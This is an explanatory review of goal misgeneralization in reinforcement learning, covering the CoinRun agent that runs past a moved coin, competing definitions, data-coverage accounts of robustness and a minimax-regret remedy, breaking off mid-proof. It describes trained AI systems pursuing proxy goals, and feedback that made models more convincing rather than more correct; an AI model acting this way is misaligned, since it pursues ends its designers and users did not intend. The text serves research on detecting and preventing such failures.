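# Whether more varied training prevents goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

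## Goal misgeneralization and the question about training variety

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the feedback during its training was correct. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, gets past enemies and chasms, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, next to the end wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the program still dodged the enemies and cleared the chasms, but it generally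 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### What happened in CoinRun

The agent is the program that acts. At each time step, the CoinRun agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the game and chooses one of fifteen actions. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network. After each step the game gives a numerical reward, which is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards in one playthrough. Later rewards usually count slightly less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1 (0.999 in these experiments). Training ran for 200 million time steps and adjusted the network to raise the average return.

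The designers intend the agent to pursue the goal that the reward expresses (get the coin), but training does not put that goal into the network directly. It responds only to how much return the agent's actions produce. If running to the right produces as much return as seeking the coin, the return does not favor either behavior.

A CoinRun level is one layout of platforms, enemies and a coin. The levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds each one from a random seed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed the game this way because researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, where memorizing a level can't be told apart from being good at the game. There are about four billion possible seeds, so they could always test an agent on levels it had never seen. CoinRun later became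 part of Procgen, a suite of sixteen procedurally generated games. The CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of crates, the position and type of obstacles, and the artwork (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*), but it does not vary where the coin goes.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of testing on unseen levels. The new levels may come from the same distribution as the training levels, or from a different one, which is called a distribution shift. The original CoinRun tests drew new levels from the same distribution. Langosco and colleagues introduced a narrow shift by changing only the position of the coin.

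Two experiments suggest that the agent ignored the coin, rather than pursuing it and failing to reach it in unfamiliar places. In a replication reported in *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moves, jumps or drops to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

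The agent pursues a proxy goal, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In normal levels, "go right" and "go to the end wall" also lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which one the agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

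### Two definitions

Two definitions of goal misgeneralization are in common use, and both come from 2022.

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's reward in the new situation is low and its behaviour there is easier to explain as goal-directed than as the output of a fixed rule. They take the second condition from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which illustrates it with examples. Supposing that a falling stone aims at the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, which takes a few words, than by its mechanism, which is a huge list of weights.

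To turn this into a number, take a recorded path τ through the environment and compute how probable it is under each kind of explanation:

P(τ | agent) = sum over goals R of P(τ | R) × η(R)

P(τ | device) = sum over fixed rules d of P(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is the weight that the observer gives each goal or rule beforehand. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger than the second on average over the paths that the policy produces. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. For paths that led reliably to the spot where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route, it gave about 0.07. The measure therefore separated the two cases correctly, at least on this small grid. They concede that it scales badly, because a sensible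 weighting over possible goals is hard to write down and the sums soon become intractable. For CoinRun, the judgement about whether the behaviour is goal-directed rests on behavioural checks like the invisible coin and the permeable wall.

Shah and colleagues define the matter through capabilities. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other one. They say expressly that the model need not contain any internal representation of a goal, or any desire to pursue it. (The measure used by Langosco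 and colleagues does not look inside the network either; it reads only the path.)

In practice, the two definitions differ because Shah and colleagues require that the agent could have done the right thing. If a CoinRun agent never learned to turn round and go left, and the coin is on a ledge it can reach only by doubling back, the agent will run to the right end and score nothing. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the reward is low and the running looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues would first ask whether brief tuning could get the agent onto the ledge. If it could not, they would call this a capability failure. Their definition seems better for judging fixes because it separates two problems that may need different ones, though "a little tuning" is vague and they call the definition provisional.

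There is some evidence that the real CoinRun agent already had the skill. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins. They used an estimate of the coin reward that their algorithm had inferred and one bit of human feedback had confirmed. The agent then got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. The extra steps were one two-thousandth of the original training, which is not much time to learn a new skill from scratch.

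Shah and colleagues also don't restrict goal misgeneralization to reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every expression had two unknowns, and in each dialogue the model asked the user for the values of the unknowns before answering. When given 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but it had carried over the pattern of asking at least one question first.

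All of this presupposes that agents behave coherently enough outside their training distribution to be usefully described as having goals, and often they do. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach particular coloured shapes, then put each agent in 276 unfamiliar environments that each contained a pair of objects. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to fit a single score for every object. In 89.73 percent of cases on the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required this consistency, because no agent in this group had faced two objects at once.

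### Failures that look similar

In capability misgeneralization, the agent stops acting competently. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which must visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a 3D world. The agent does not know the order at the start, but in training an expert bot often walks the correct route, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it can no longer navigate competently and gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigates as well as before but follows the bot and collects repeated penalties. It scores far lower than an agent that moves at random, even though its observations include its past rewards.

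This is also why goal misgeneralization gets separate attention. An agent whose skills have broken down usually earns no reward, and any harm it does is accidental, whereas an agent that pursues the wrong goal with its skills intact can use them to reach states that the broken agent would never reach by chance.

The other related problem is a wrongly specified reward, where the agent earns high reward for behaviour its designers didn't want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of human feedback that made AI systems more convincing without making them more correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores well when the reward is wrongly specified, but in goal misgeneralization it would score poorly if the training reward were applied, as when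 the CoinRun agent misses the coin.

Goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from a faulty reward when nobody knows exactly what the reward was. InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so that the goal of giving informative answers fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was at fault and this is not a case of goal misgeneralization.

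### Would more variety help?

More varied training is a natural remedy to suggest for the CoinRun agent, and it does work for capability misgeneralization in the same game. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2018 that agents trained on only 100 levels solved about 99 percent of those levels but 67 percent of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the better of their two network designs solved 98 percent of both training and new levels.

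But the agent that ran past the coin had already been trained on varied levels. In the 2019 Procgen experiments, agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance, and Langosco and colleagues used 100,000. Their levels differed in layout, hazards and scenery, and the agent learned to cope with new versions of all three. Variety may even help make the failure possible. Langosco and colleagues name a sufficiently diverse training environment as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of moves has no general skills to apply to the wrong goal.

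"More variety" can mean more levels from the same generator, but a million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would still reward running right as much as seeking the coin. It can also mean changing the generator to vary something it used to hold fixed. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed", and placing some training coins at random does reduce the failure. But the people who chose that remedy already knew which proxy goal they needed to prevent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that covering every situation an agent will face is becoming infeasible as its tasks grow more open-ended, and that proxy goals arise from this incomplete coverage. Shah and colleagues add that some features stay constant throughout any training period without anyone thinking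 of them as features, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war.

Varying one feature also does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared at random places in a maze, so no fixed position could serve as a proxy. When the test offered a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agent usually went for the gem. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, and training could not distinguish the goal of reaching lines from the goal of reaching yellow objects, because the line was always yellow. The open question is whether varying the right features broadly enough eventually leaves only the intended goal, or whether each proxy goal ruled out is replaced by another that fits the wider training set just as well.

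## What coverage accounts of robustness claim

The idea that more variety would fix the CoinRun agent comes from research on image classifiers and other models that learn to predict something from examples. A model is robust if it stays accurate on data unlike its training data. On the coverage account, its robustness depends mainly on how broad the training data are. The argument has three premises:

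1. Models fail outside training because they rely on features that predict the target only there.
2. Enough variety in training removes the problem, either because it breaks the link between those features and the target or because it brings the new cases inside the training range.
3. Whatever still predicts the target well across all that variety is the right feature.

A feature here is any property of the input that a model can use, such as the background of a photo, and the target is the answer the model should give. We can apply the argument to an agent by treating reward as the target and whatever guides the agent's behavior as its features. Langosco and colleagues also draw this parallel. A classifier that uses an unreliable feature and an agent that pursues a proxy goal both do well in training and fail elsewhere, although it is hard to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill in a classifier.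 If the parallel holds, enough variety in training should prevent goal misgeneralization too.

There are many examples of models relying on features that work only in training. In the Waterbirds photo dataset, the background matches the type of bird so often that a classifier can ignore the bird. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call this a famous case of a shortcut, and the usual remedy is to randomize the backgrounds. A robot example looks even more like goal misgeneralization. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three robot-control models in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a Coke. The spoon task came from one part of their training data and the Coke task from another. Xing and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what they saw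 and ignored the instruction.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

How more varied training could help depends on what changes between training and test. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of change in *OoD-Bench*. In a diversity shift, some feature values occur only in training or only at test time, such as a drawing style that is new at test time. In a correlation shift, the same values occur in both, but they relate differently to the target. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, describing a correlation shift as one where the test data alter or reverse spurious correlations from training.

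Ye and colleagues assume that some features settle the label by a fixed rule, and they measure the shift in the remaining ones. Write p(z) for how common a feature value z is in training and q(z) for how common it is at test time. Then

diversity shift = ½ × sum of |p(z) − q(z)|, over values z that occur in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ × sum of √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values z that occur in both

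where the inner sum Σ runs over the possible labels y. (For continuous features, integrals replace the outer sums.) Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset.

A standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. Suppose there are two labels and the colours are equally common. Red digits have the first label 90 percent of the time in training and 10 percent at test time, and green digits do the opposite. No new colour appears, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. If every test digit were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

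CoinRun with a moved coin resembles the flipped colours more than the blue digits:

| Feature | Training levels | Levels with a moved coin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin | Occurs, with reward | Occurs, with reward | None |
| Reaching the right-hand end | Occurs, with reward | Occurs, usually without reward | Correlation shift |
| Platforms, enemies, artwork | Come from the generator | Come from the same generator | None |

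A coin in the middle of a level is a new value for the coin's position, so the change can fairly be called a diversity shift in that respect. But the agent was steering by its own position, and it had been to every part of a level many times in training. Its skills also survived the change because nothing it needed for running and jumping was new.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of shift may do little for the other. Ye and colleagues compared plain training, which minimizes the average error, with fifteen algorithms designed to generalize better. Most of the algorithms beat plain training on no more than one of the two kinds of dataset. They advise researchers to work out which shift they face before choosing a remedy. Similarly, evidence that variety helps with one kind of shift may not show that it helps with the other.

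### How many levels the skills needed

The coverage account fits the evidence on skills in reinforcement learning very well. An agent that has trained on 100 CoinRun levels faces something close to a diversity shift at test time, because the test layouts are new to it. In the 2018 CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or an unlimited supply, always for 256 million time steps. They then measured the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over 10,000 episodes and five repeats of the whole experiment. The table gives the results for two network designs.

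| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Simpler network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
| 500 | 99 | 80 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 91 | 76 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 97 | 84 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| Unlimited | 98 | 98 | 90 |

Cobbe and colleagues note that episodes last about 100 time steps. An agent trained on 100 levels therefore plays each one about 25,000 times and can learn what to do from details that identify the level. With thousands of levels, those details stop being useful, but responding to the platforms and enemies still works, and that is the skill the designers wanted.

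The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize varies a lot between games. In a second game, where the agent navigates random mazes and sees only nearby cells, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92 percent of those levels and 68 percent of new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 training levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered over each level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and the two scores met at about 25,600 training levels.

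In the later Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels instead of varied ones, with each completed level leading to the next. The agents got through the first several levels in most games. But when the order was random at test time, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

The choice of network also mattered, changing scores on new levels by about ten points when agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. We can't infer the agent's goal from any of these CoinRun scores, since every test level had its coin at the far right.

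### What made CLIP robust

Much of the evidence for the coverage account concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Earlier image classifiers had mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photos. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by nearly the same method as the original, most of these classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6.

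Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to explain the difference. Because a better model tends to do better on every test, they compared models by effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy expected on that test from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. They considered five explanations: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of language during training, the wording of the text prompts at test time, and the training objective.

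"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether learning from language makes image models more robust. One model was trained on the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photos, and another on ordinary class labels for the same photos. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

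Then they turned to a set of 15 million Flickr photos on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a model on the images alone, then on rough labels they got by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet, against 37.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on the same photos, and was about as robust. Neither changing the prompts nor using CLIP-like objectives on ImageNet improved robustness. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. The remaining explanation was the kinds of images in the training set.

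This is a strong result, but it comes from ruling out other explanations and doesn't show what web images do for a model. They might break correlations that a narrower dataset contains, or they might include the kinds of pictures that are counted as new in the tests.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 7.9 percent of a large web image collection was sketches, paintings, clip art and the like, which it calls renditions. The team labelled 19,000 of the images by hand, trained classifiers to tell renditions from ordinary photos, and used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million photos. A CLIP model trained on this set scored 17.8 percent on rendition tests from which the team had removed stray photos. Replacing 13 million of the training photos with renditions raised the score to 40.8 percent and hardly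 changed accuracy on photos. The gap between photo-only models and models trained on the mixed web collection stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photos did not make up for the missing renditions.

A good part of CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore comes from coverage, because it had trained on drawings. But variety also helps with styles that are missing from training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles and tested them on sketches of certain classes. Models trained almost entirely on photos scored 19.5 percent. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1 percent. Models that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3 percent, so variety in other styles closed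 a little under half of the gap.

Two of their other results are harder for the account to explain. Adding sketches of some classes to the training data made the models slightly worse at recognizing sketches of the remaining classes (28.1 percent accuracy, against 30.1 percent with no sketches). Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a new shortcut, which was to assume that a sketch always shows one of the classes that had sketches in training. To check, they instead added sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9 percent.

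In the other result, a model was trained on images in many styles, including doodles of some classes. It recognized 50.7 percent of doodles from those classes but only 1.7 percent of doodles from the others. Kempf and colleagues first blamed captions that mentioned the style, but removing them didn't help. They now think the network processes doodles largely separately from photos, so what it learns about dogs from photos doesn't carry over to doodles of dogs. If that is right, the model didn't fail by relying on a misleading feature, and the first premise doesn't cover every failure.

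Results from self-driving research are similarly mixed. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports that training on two sets of driving conditions instead of one raised a model's accuracy in one unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6 to 70.1 percent. But with three sets, accuracy in another setting fell from 99.1 to 94.1 percent, perhaps because a network of limited size had to fit more varied data.

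No training set can include every combination of style, object, lighting and so on. How well a model generalizes from a few combinations depends on how it represents its input, so the data alone doesn't determine how much variety is enough. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that handling all unseen combinations requires a representation that is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, at right angles to each other. They find that CLIP and two other families of image models partly have this structure, and that models with more of it do better on new combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that when a representation is a sum of this kind, two combinations for each value are enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20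 of the 100 possible pairs.

### Pooled data can create a shortcut

The sketch result above suggests that adding data can create a misleading correlation as well as remove one. Xing and colleagues develop this point for robots, and their main example is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes that many teams recorded, each with its own robots, rooms and cameras.

Suppose two teams contribute equal amounts of data. Within each team's data, the camera viewpoint is independent of which object the robot should pick up, but the teams share no viewpoints or objects. In the pooled data, the viewpoint therefore identifies the team, which narrows down the object. This gives exactly one bit of information about the object, because the two teams are equally likely.

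To judge how strong this link is, Xing and colleagues compare it with the total variety in the data, which they measure by entropy. The entropy of viewpoints, for example, is the average number of bits it takes to specify one. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) spells out the step that leads to their formula. In the pooled data, the entropy of each factor is the average of its entropies in the two datasets, plus one bit for which dataset it is. Write C for the sum of the four entropies within the datasets (viewpoints and objects, for each team). Then

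strength of the link = 2 × 1 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each team has one viewpoint and one object, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the object can be predicted perfectly from the viewpoint. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common objects per team, C is 8 and the strength falls to one third.

This supports the claim that variety weakens shortcuts, but however large C becomes, the viewpoint still carries one bit of information because it identifies the team. Only overlap between the datasets removes that information. Xing and colleagues give a second formula, an upper bound on the strength of the link. The bound falls to zero when the two datasets contain all the same values.

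Viewpoint and object can stay correlated in pooled data even when both teams use the same viewpoints and objects, because the teams may use them at different frequencies. Suppose two teams collect equal amounts of data with the same two viewpoints and two objects, each choosing viewpoint and object independently. One team uses the first viewpoint 90 percent of the time and the first object 90 percent of the time, and the other uses the second of each 90 percent of the time. In the pooled data, 82 percent of the examples from the first viewpoint show the first object.

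In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three robot models on two datasets that differed in viewpoint and object position, then tested them with the pairings swapped. The models relied less on viewpoint when each dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two ranges were closer together. But when the researchers went from 2 viewpoints to 10 by giving each task its own, one model's success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero. The added viewpoints made the data more varied, but each one was also a new clue to the task.

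A further experiment used a real robot arm and π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets. The model was tuned on recordings of one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When tested with the pairings swapped, it succeeded 20 percent of the time and often carried out the task that had gone with that viewpoint in training. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised the success rate to 75 percent.

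The swapped pairings of the first two objects were still missing from training, so the gain came from breaking a correlation and not from including the test cases. Filling in the missing pairings with software-generated views of each object from the other camera raised success only to 55 percent. A few recordings that broke the correlation achieved what a million episodes had not, but these are small experiments, and Xing and colleagues say they haven't identified which correlations models exploit in the full collection.

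### How many environments are enough

The remaining premise is that whatever still predicts the target across all the variety is the right feature. This is true only if there is enough variety, and in one simple model we can say exactly how much is enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a training method that tries to keep only features whose link with the label is the same in every training environment. An environment here is a dataset from one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera.

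In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The d environmental (spurious) features relate to it differently in each one. In environment e, they equal y × μₑ plus noise with variance σₑ², where μₑ is a list of d numbers that give the strength and direction of each feature's link with the label. The learner receives a linear mixture of all the features. It has unlimited data from each of E environments and knows which environment each example comes from.

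Invariant risk minimization searches for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Among the solutions that meet this condition, it picks the one with the lowest average error.

Could a combination of spurious features meet the condition? Give each spurious feature a weight, write p for the list of weights (scaled to length one), and add the weighted features up. In environment e, the sum has mean y × (p·μₑ) and variance σₑ². The best weight for a classifier to put on such a quantity is 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ². For one classifier to be the best everywhere, this has to come out the same in every environment:

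p·μₑ = c × σₑ² for e = 1, …, E, with the same number c each time

There are E equations here and d weights to choose. If E is at most d and the μₑ are independent, a solution always exists. A classifier that uses this solution has more information than one that uses only the invariant features, so its training error is lower and the method selects it. If E is greater than d, the equations have no solution except in special cases, so the classifier does not use the spurious features. The number of training environments must therefore exceed the number of spurious features.

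For example, with noise of variance 1, two spurious features might have strengths 3 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 3 in another. Each feature is unreliable by itself, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments, so it can't be identified as spurious from the training data. If both strengths were −2 at test time, the sum would point to the wrong label. A third training environment where both strengths are 1 would rule out the sum, because its strength there is 2, and no other weighting of the features has the same non-zero strength in all three.

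This result depends on the number of environments, and more examples from the same environment don't help. The 100,000 CoinRun levels therefore count as a single environment as far as the coin is concerned, because the reward was at the right-hand end in all of them.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments on synthetic data. Making the training environments more diverse raised the recovery score from 0.20 to 1.0. Using ten times as many examples also helped, but less and less once the environments were diverse.

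Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real data to have far more spurious features than there are training environments. Neural networks raise a further problem because they are not restricted to linear combinations. For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and relies on the spurious ones everywhere else. It passes the method's test almost perfectly, but far enough from the training environments it behaves like a classifier that never learned to ignore the spurious features. If the link between those features and the label is reversed there, it gets nearly every answer wrong.

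The only guarantee they can offer in the non-linear case requires training environments that cover the whole space of possible ones, and they point out that plain training would then do just as well. This is a worst case, and a real network may not learn anything so perverse. The robot arm, for example, did much better than the guarantee after seeing one extra object from both sides. But outside the linear model, breaking correlations is not guaranteed to work, and how well it works depends on which solution the network learns.

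## Levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy

An agent that runs past the coin loses no reward in training unless some training levels put the coin somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues precisely define the levels that separate an intended goal from a proxy and prove two theorems about them. Their main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

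### Two kinds of level

V(π, θ) is the average return that a policy π earns in a level θ on the intended goal. W(π, θ) is the average return that the same behaviour would earn if the reward were for the proxy goal instead. Training never uses W, and we need it only to define perfect pursuit of the proxy.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes W there also maximizes V. In such a level, the mouse can pursue the corner perfectly without losing any return.

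A level is C-distinguishing, where C is a number of at least 0, if some policy that maximizes W there falls more than C short of the best possible V:

V(π, θ) < (highest V that any policy can reach in θ) − C

In the maze, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the discount factor of 0.999 makes shorter routes slightly better. A playthrough ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps.

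| Maze | What perfect pursuit of the corner allows | Type of level |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Only the shortest route to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, open routes to both | Staying in the corner and never getting the cheese | Distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, corner walled off | Anything, because no behaviour reaches the corner | Distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere and walled off | Nothing that costs return, because no behaviour reaches the cheese | Non-distinguishing |

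The last two rows are easy to get wrong. Moving the cheese doesn't make a level distinguishing if the mouse can't reach it. A corner-seeking mouse also won't necessarily fail on a distinguishing level, because if walls block the corner, it might bump into the cheese while trying to get there. The definition requires only that at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does badly at the intended goal.

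The number C sets how much of the return a proxy must lose for a level to count as distinguishing. A proxy that sends the mouse on a 20-step detour before it takes the cheese loses about 2 percent of the return, so the level is C-distinguishing for C = 0.01 but not for C = 0.05. A proxy that makes the mouse miss the cheese loses the whole return. When C is 0, every level belongs to one of the two types. When C is larger, levels where the proxy loses only a little belong to neither.

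A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change between training and deployment that makes distinguishing levels more common. The training share α is the probability that a level drawn in training is C-distinguishing, and the deployment share β is the same probability at deployment, so 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. For the original CoinRun levels and the proxy "go right", α was exactly 0.

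### Why ordinary training can accept the proxy

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise the average return. It rarely reaches the best possible average, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can end at any policy whose average return is within a slack ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

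By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training could end at a policy that, at deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than β × C short of the best possible average on the intended goal.

The proof builds this policy level by level, which is possible because the policy observes which level it is in. In each non-distinguishing level, it does whatever is best for the proxy. By definition, this is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In each distinguishing level, it follows a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the intended goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it can lose at most 1 in any such level, and these levels make up a share α of training. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. At deployment, it loses more than C in the share β of levels that are distinguishing, so its average loss is more than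 β × C.

Suppose there are 10,000 training mazes, all solvable, and 100 of them have the cheese away from the corner. Suppose also that cheese away from the corner never lies on the mouse's way there. For simplicity, there is no discount, and a policy scores 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. A policy that always goes to the corner gets the cheese in 9,900 mazes, so it averages 0.99. The best possible average is 1, and α is 0.01. If the slack is 0.01 or more, the corner policy counts as trained, even though it scores 0 on mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

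A reader who saw only the training average of 0.99 could not tell this policy from one that seeks the cheese but fails in one maze out of a hundred.

Theorem 1 is about which policies are possible. The corner policy is within the slack, but so are a policy that seeks the cheese everywhere and one that freezes whenever the cheese isn't in the corner. The corner policy seems more worrying than the freezing one because it follows a single simple rule, but the proof doesn't use simplicity. Which policy training finds depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem.

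### Minimax regret

One response is to stop judging a policy by its average over a fixed set of levels. The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = (highest V that any policy can reach in θ) − V(π, θ)

Expected regret on a distribution of levels is the average gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return. The corner policy has a regret of 0 in each of the 9,900 ordinary mazes and 1 in each of the other 100.

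Minimax expected regret is the objective of finding the policy whose expected regret is lowest when the distribution of levels is the worst one for that policy. If Λ stands for any distribution over a specified set of levels, training looks for

the π that minimizes [ the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ) ]

We can picture this as a game between the agent and an adversary, another program that chooses the levels on which the current policy has the highest regret. The agent trains on those levels, its policy changes, and the adversary chooses again.

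The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimizing worst-case regret in 1951 as a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used this rule to choose training levels in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They point out that other ways of choosing levels also follow old decision rules. Domain randomization follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest follows Abraham Wald's maximin principle.

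When the mouse can reach the cheese in every maze, maximin favours the cheese-seeking policy over the corner policy, because the corner policy gets its lowest return in exactly the 100 mazes that matter. But if walls block the cheese in just one of the 10,000 mazes, every policy has a lowest return of 0, and maximin no longer favours the cheese-seeking policy. Regret avoids this problem because the best policy also gets 0 in the blocked maze, so every policy's regret there is 0 and the adversary has no reason to choose it.

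Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that minimized return. In most runs, about 80 percent of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

Theorem 2 gives the corresponding guarantee for regret. If a policy's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return at deployment is within ε of the best possible. The argument is short:

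1. The deployment distribution is one of the distributions the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret at deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
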